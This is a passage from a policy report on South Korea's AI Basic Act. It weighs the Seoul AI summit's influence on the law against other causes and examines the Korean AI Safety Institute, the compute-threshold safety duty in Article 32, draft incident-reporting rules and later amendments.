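The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) did not mention the summit in its announcement of the vote, although its minister had hosted the ministerial session. The ministry cited the American executive order on AI of October 2023 and the EU AI Act. It said South Korea needed a basic law to become more competitive and to encourage trustworthy uses of AI, and it credited an agreement between the parties. Yoo said the Act would reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments. The omission suggests that the ministry did not consider the summit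 one of its better arguments, but it does not prove that the summit had no effect, since a ministry promoting a law to industry might naturally talk about investment rather than diplomacy.

The sponsors gave similar reasons. In August, Kwon said in Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* that having no rules was a much greater risk than the delays caused by minor disagreements. Lee Hae-min wanted a law "positioned between Europe and the U.S." Asia Economy's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry* reports that Jo In-cheol, another Democratic Party sponsor, pointed to foreign laws and investment, Korea's lack of a legal basis for supporting or regulating AI, and civic groups' worries about safety.

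Press accounts of the September hearing and the December committee debate do not mention anyone citing the summit either. These accounts are selective, so a speaker may have mentioned it in passing, but reporters would probably have covered an argument that changed many votes.

### Other explanations

The EU AI Act came up far more often than the summit. Asia Economy credited it with giving the Korean bill momentum, and the Science Ministry's legal panel had studied it in April. The EU Act may have influenced the decision to legislate more than the content of the Korean law. Andrews saw some European influence in the law's treatment of risk, human oversight and record-keeping. But Seth Hays, of the consultancy APAC GATES, told Andrews that the law showed no sign of a "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad, because it concentrated on immediate concerns such as labelling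 AI-generated content. Shin & Kim noted that the Korean law also regulates by risk but has neither the EU's four risk levels nor its bans.

Companies were just as persistent in wanting certainty. In April, an anonymous start-up head told Asia Economy that AI businesses needed a legal foundation, but worried that regulation could hold back the market. Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported that industry welcomed the end of uncertainty when the Judiciary Committee approved the bill in December.

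The EU's law and Korean companies' requests for certainty help to explain why an AI law had broad support, but not why the Assembly passed one in December after failing to do so seven months earlier. The European Parliament had approved the EU's law in March 2024, and Korean companies were already asking for certainty that spring, yet the old bill still lapsed in May.

The scandal over sexually explicit deepfakes, many of them of women and girls, fits the timing better. It caused public alarm in the summer of 2024, but the Assembly responded in September with a separate criminal law, as Lee recounts. In the debate on the AI bills, civic groups cited deepfakes as a danger of focusing too heavily on promoting AI. Andrews connects the Act's labelling requirement with the government's crackdown on explicit deepfakes. The scandal probably made that requirement easier to accept, but there is less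 reason to think it decided whether the Act passed.

The clearest change between May and December was in relations between the parties over this bill. The committees had not met in May, but in November the policy chiefs reached an agreement, and the Science Committee approved the merged bill within two weeks. Under the agreement, the ruling party got support for industry, the opposition got duties on high-impact AI, and companies avoided the bans they feared. The agreement held through martial law and an impeachment. Choi stresses the "overwhelming bipartisan support" for the Act despite that turmoil in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

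The summit may have helped the parties agree by drawing attention to AI, but the EU's law and industry's demands are better documented reasons. The parties also had a new four-year term to negotiate, whereas the previous Assembly had only a week left when the summit ended.

### The other host

By the end of 2025 the United Kingdom had not passed a law comparable to the AI Basic Act, even though it had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul. Any pressure to legislate that comes from hosting was therefore not enough to produce such a law there. Rishi Sunak's government preferred to rely on existing regulators. Sunak called a general election on the second day of the Seoul summit, and his party lost. The new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

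The British government also did not include legislation among the results it publicised. Its *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) featured the companies' safety commitments, the network of safety institutes, the ministers' work on severe risks and a new San Francisco office for Britain's institute.

This comparison shows that hosting a summit is not enough to produce an AI law. It does not rule out a smaller effect in South Korea, where a bill was already drafted and a ministry wanted it passed. The British government set up an AI safety institute in 2023 and was still running it without a dedicated statute at the end of 2025, which shows that a government could keep a promise like Yoon's without asking its parliament for a law.

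## The AI Safety Institute and the safety duties in the Act

Two articles of the AI Basic Act correspond to promises made in Seoul. Article 12 provides for the Korean AI Safety Institute, which President Yoon had promised the other leaders. Article 32 requires developers of very large models to manage their risks, as companies had promised to do in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. There is good evidence linking the institute to the summit, but almost none linking the duty on developers to it.

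### From announcement to opening

Yoon first announced the institute in his opening remarks at the summit on 21 May 2024, saying that it would join a global network for AI safety. The government was already working towards it. A presidential official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* said that AI safety was a key part of an AI and semiconductor plan from 9 April. Officials were still discussing where to put the institute, how to set it up and how to pay for it.

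The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. The Science Ministry called it a follow-up to the summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first director was Kim Myung-joo, the information-security professor who had warned before the summit that foreign rules could shut out Korean companies. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, including Naver, KT, Kakao and Seoul National University, agreed to work together on research, policy and evaluation.

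The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* describes the institute's three main sections. One studies policy, works with foreign institutes and responds to national security risks. Another classifies risks and evaluates AI systems, and the third does basic research. The institute also offers companies a consulting service.

Kim said at the opening that the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The previous week, Kim had attended a San Francisco meeting of the international network of safety institutes, which the leaders had proposed in the Seoul Statement of Intent. There, Kim talked to European officials about possible regulatory exemptions for Korean firms entering the European market. South Korea also agreed to study, with Japan and Singapore, why AI gives different answers to the same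 question in different languages and cultures.

One advantage of being close to industry is that a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a body that cannot punish it. But the company can also refuse, as Britain's institute had reportedly found before the summit. The Korean institute's partners also include some of the companies whose models it might have to criticise.

### What Article 12 added

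Article 12 places the institute under the Science Ministry. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a study by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, the institute's tasks are to analyse risks, develop standards and technologies for evaluating safety, and cooperate with other countries. The institute had taken on all of this work before the Act passed.

The Act gave that work a more durable basis, since a later government would need the Assembly's agreement to remove the article. Still, a statute does not guarantee that an institution will function. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center, but *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) points out that nobody had set one up by July 2026. The Safety Institute, by contrast, opened without a statute because the president had promised it and the ministry wanted it.

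The Act makes the ministry, not the institute, the regulator. FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that under Article 40 the ministry investigates suspected violations, inspects companies' premises and records, and orders companies to correct violations. Developers also send their reports on large models to the minister. ITIF considers much of the Act's regulation too heavy but wants the Assembly to strengthen the institute. It proposes that the institute test AI already in use in sensitive sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings.

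The institute would need many more people to do that. In September 2026 it had six staff doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). It also had a far smaller budget and far less computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. Six people could examine a few models closely but could not keep up with every major release.

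The government's wider spending plans follow the same pattern. For 2027, the Science Ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports these figures, which a Democratic Party lawmaker obtained from the ministry. The safety figure covers more than the institute. Data centres and chips cost much more than researchers, so some gap is inevitable, but that does not explain why the institute has so few evaluators.

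Kim was still director in November 2026. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim said that a state moving to an AI society must give citizens somewhere to take their new concerns. This is a broader role than Kim described at the opening, which focused on helping companies.

### The duty on large models

Article 32 applies to an AI model or system that meets three conditions. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission by a software industry lobby, lists them:

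1. Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety and basic rights on a wide scale.

The Act left the first figure to the Enforcement Decree, which sets it in Article 24, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Lee describes the threshold as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, but the Decree counts the total operations used in training.

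A common rule of thumb shows what the figure means in practice. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take two hypothetical models, both trained on 20 trillion tokens:

- A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It is above the threshold, and Article 32 applies if the model also meets the other two conditions.
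- A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Article 32 does not apply, however capable or dangerous the model turns out to be.

The Commitments could still cover the smaller model because they define frontier AI by capability, not computing power. A developer that trained more efficiently could have a frontier model under the Commitments but no duty under Article 32. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the technical thresholds would cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

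ITIF wants to drop the compute threshold because computing power does not reliably predict risk. The example of the smaller model supports that criticism. But a developer can estimate its computing use before training starts, and a start-up can tell immediately that the duty does not apply to it. ITIF's alternative, testing models already in use, would come too late for some of the risks that worried the ministers in Seoul, such as help with making biological weapons. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine early, provided the government can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

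### How the duty compares with the companies' promises

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout the model's life, including before release | Throughout the model's life |
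| Thresholds | Each company defines what level of severe risk is intolerable | The compute figure decides which models are covered; no level of intolerable risk |
| Halting | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below its threshold | No equivalent rule |
| Publication | A public safety framework | Results go to the minister |
| Reporting | More detail for trusted bodies such as governments | Results to the minister; a draft rule adds incident reports |
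| Enforcement | None | Investigation, corrective order, then a fine for ignoring the order |

The largest gap concerns when a developer must halt a model's release, because Article 32 requires developers to reduce risks but does not define how much risk may remain. The ministry can order a company to stop a practice that breaks the Act, so it could act against a developer that skipped its risk assessment. Its case would be weaker against a developer that assessed a grave danger, took some precautions, reported everything and released the model anyway.

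The public would also learn less from Article 32 than from the Commitments. Shin & Kim list a duty to post the main points of a risk management plan for high-impact AI, but for large models they list only the submission to the minister. Outsiders could read and grade the frameworks that companies published after Seoul, as SaferAI did, but they cannot do this with a confidential filing.

The Act goes further on enforcement than anything agreed at the summit, though its fines are small. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches Article 32 is fined only if it ignores a corrective order. The duty also applies to foreign developers, because the Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in South Korea. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative to submit their safety results.

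### Incident reports and modified models

The ministry was still working out the details in August 2026, when BSA commented on a draft notice for carrying out Article 32. The draft sets a timetable for reporting safety incidents, which the Commitments do not. A company would have to tell the ministry about an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would report on its initial response within seven days of that first notice, and on the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

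BSA called these deadlines too short and the definition of an incident too vague. The objection to the deadlines is stronger for the final report than for the first, because a company can say within a day that something has gone wrong but may well need more than two weeks to find out why a large model failed. BSA also noted that the EU generally allows 15 days for a first report, as does California unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

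The draft would also extend the duty to a company whose "substantial modification" of someone else's model brings it within Article 32, but it does not define that term. For example, if a developer trained a model with 750 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, it would use 9 × 10^25 operations. If another company then trained the model on 3 trillion more tokens, the total would rise to about 1.04 × 10^26, and that company could take on the full duty. BSA objects that the second company would not have the original training data or test results, and wants to limit that company's responsibility to the changes it made. But because the original model was below the threshold, nobody would have to assess its existing risks under BSA's proposal.

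BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished reviewing the Act. BSA's members include Amazon's cloud division, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had made the Seoul promises themselves or through a parent company. The request shows that companies willing to make voluntary promises may still resist binding rules on the same subject, although BSA did not reject the idea of a safety duty.

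### Where the duty came from

The resemblance between Article 32 and the Commitments is not good evidence that one led to the other. Assessing and reducing risks throughout a product's life is ordinary risk management, and Article 32 lacks the more distinctive parts of the Commitments, which are the risk thresholds and the promise to halt.

The Decree's compute threshold is more likely to be modelled on the American executive order of October 2023 than on the Commitments, which contain no compute threshold. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure the Decree uses, and the Science Ministry cited the order when the Act passed. The ministry also cited the EU AI Act, which applies extra duties to general-purpose models from a lower figure, 10^25. Korean officials may also have had the companies' promises in mind.

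### A law without fines, for now

The Act and the Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* gives deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation as examples of such cases. Companies have had a legal duty under Article 32 since January, but throughout 2026 they face little more risk from breaking it than from breaking a promise made at the Seoul summit.

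The ministry granted this period after businesses complained. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. At least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. Few of those start-ups could have been worried about Article 32, since hardly any would train a model that large. The rules on labelling AI-generated content and on high-impact AI affect many more companies, and Lee reports that businesses found the definition of high-impact AI unclear.

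Groups that want stronger protection say the definition of high-impact AI is too narrow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports complaints that the government had added no new sectors to the Act's list and had left out surveillance AI. The ministry's interpretation seems to support these groups' objection. According to Asia News Network, high-impact AI means fully automated systems in critical sectors, and the government said in January that no service in South Korea qualified.

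This matters for job applicants, whom critics had cited as an example in arguing against "allow first, regulate later". CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists hiring as a high-impact use. But if only fully automated decisions count, a company could rank applicants with AI, have a manager approve the result, and avoid the duties to manage risks and explain the outcome.

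Human rights lawyers also say that the Act does little for victims of AI-enabled fraud or impersonation. Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's model, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would only require a label on such an image. South Korea punishes the makers of explicit deepfakes under a separate criminal law, which gives victims some protection, but only after the harm has occurred.

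### The amendments

The Assembly first amended the Act before it took effect. The amendment passed on 30 December 2025, and the parts that needed no further rules came into force with the Act, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The rest was due to follow on 21 July 2026. The changes mostly promote AI. Public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods and services, and officials who buy them are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The state may also help people who cannot afford AI services.

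The amendment also provides for an "AI institute", which is easy to confuse with the Safety Institute. In the list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the new research institutes appear in Articles 22-2 and 22-3, in the chapter on developing technology and industry, while the Safety Institute remains in Article 12. Digital Today's summary of the amendment mentions no change to the Safety Institute's tasks or powers.

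Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers proposed further changes to the Act in nine bills, which *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys. Some would relax the labelling rules, while others would add protections, for instance by treating AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do.

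Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed the bill closest to the summit's concerns. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The government could cover a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, and would no longer depend on the developer's own judgment of the risk. It would also need people who can judge that risk, and the institute's six evaluators may not be enough.

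Ahn Cheol-soo, who sponsored AI bills in both the 21st and 22nd National Assemblies, wants the Act revised further to favour industry. In an interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026), Ahn argued that South Korea was too far behind the United States and China in talent and money to apply equally strict rules, and that the Assembly should revise the Act at least once a year. Ahn also blamed disputes over broadcasting in the Science Committee, which now has most of the new bills, for delaying the original law.

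The ministry has been preparing its own revision. In March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate sections for scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began drafting clauses in September, and the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). If the sections disagree sharply, the drafters may offer alternative versions of a clause. Civil society groups, which complained in May 2024 that the government had not invited them to the summit, have a formal role in the revision.

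On 6 November, the presidential committee on AI decided that the government should generally amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and national security, as *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports. The Act exempts those fields, and the committee wants a separate law for them, as the science minister had suggested in December 2024.
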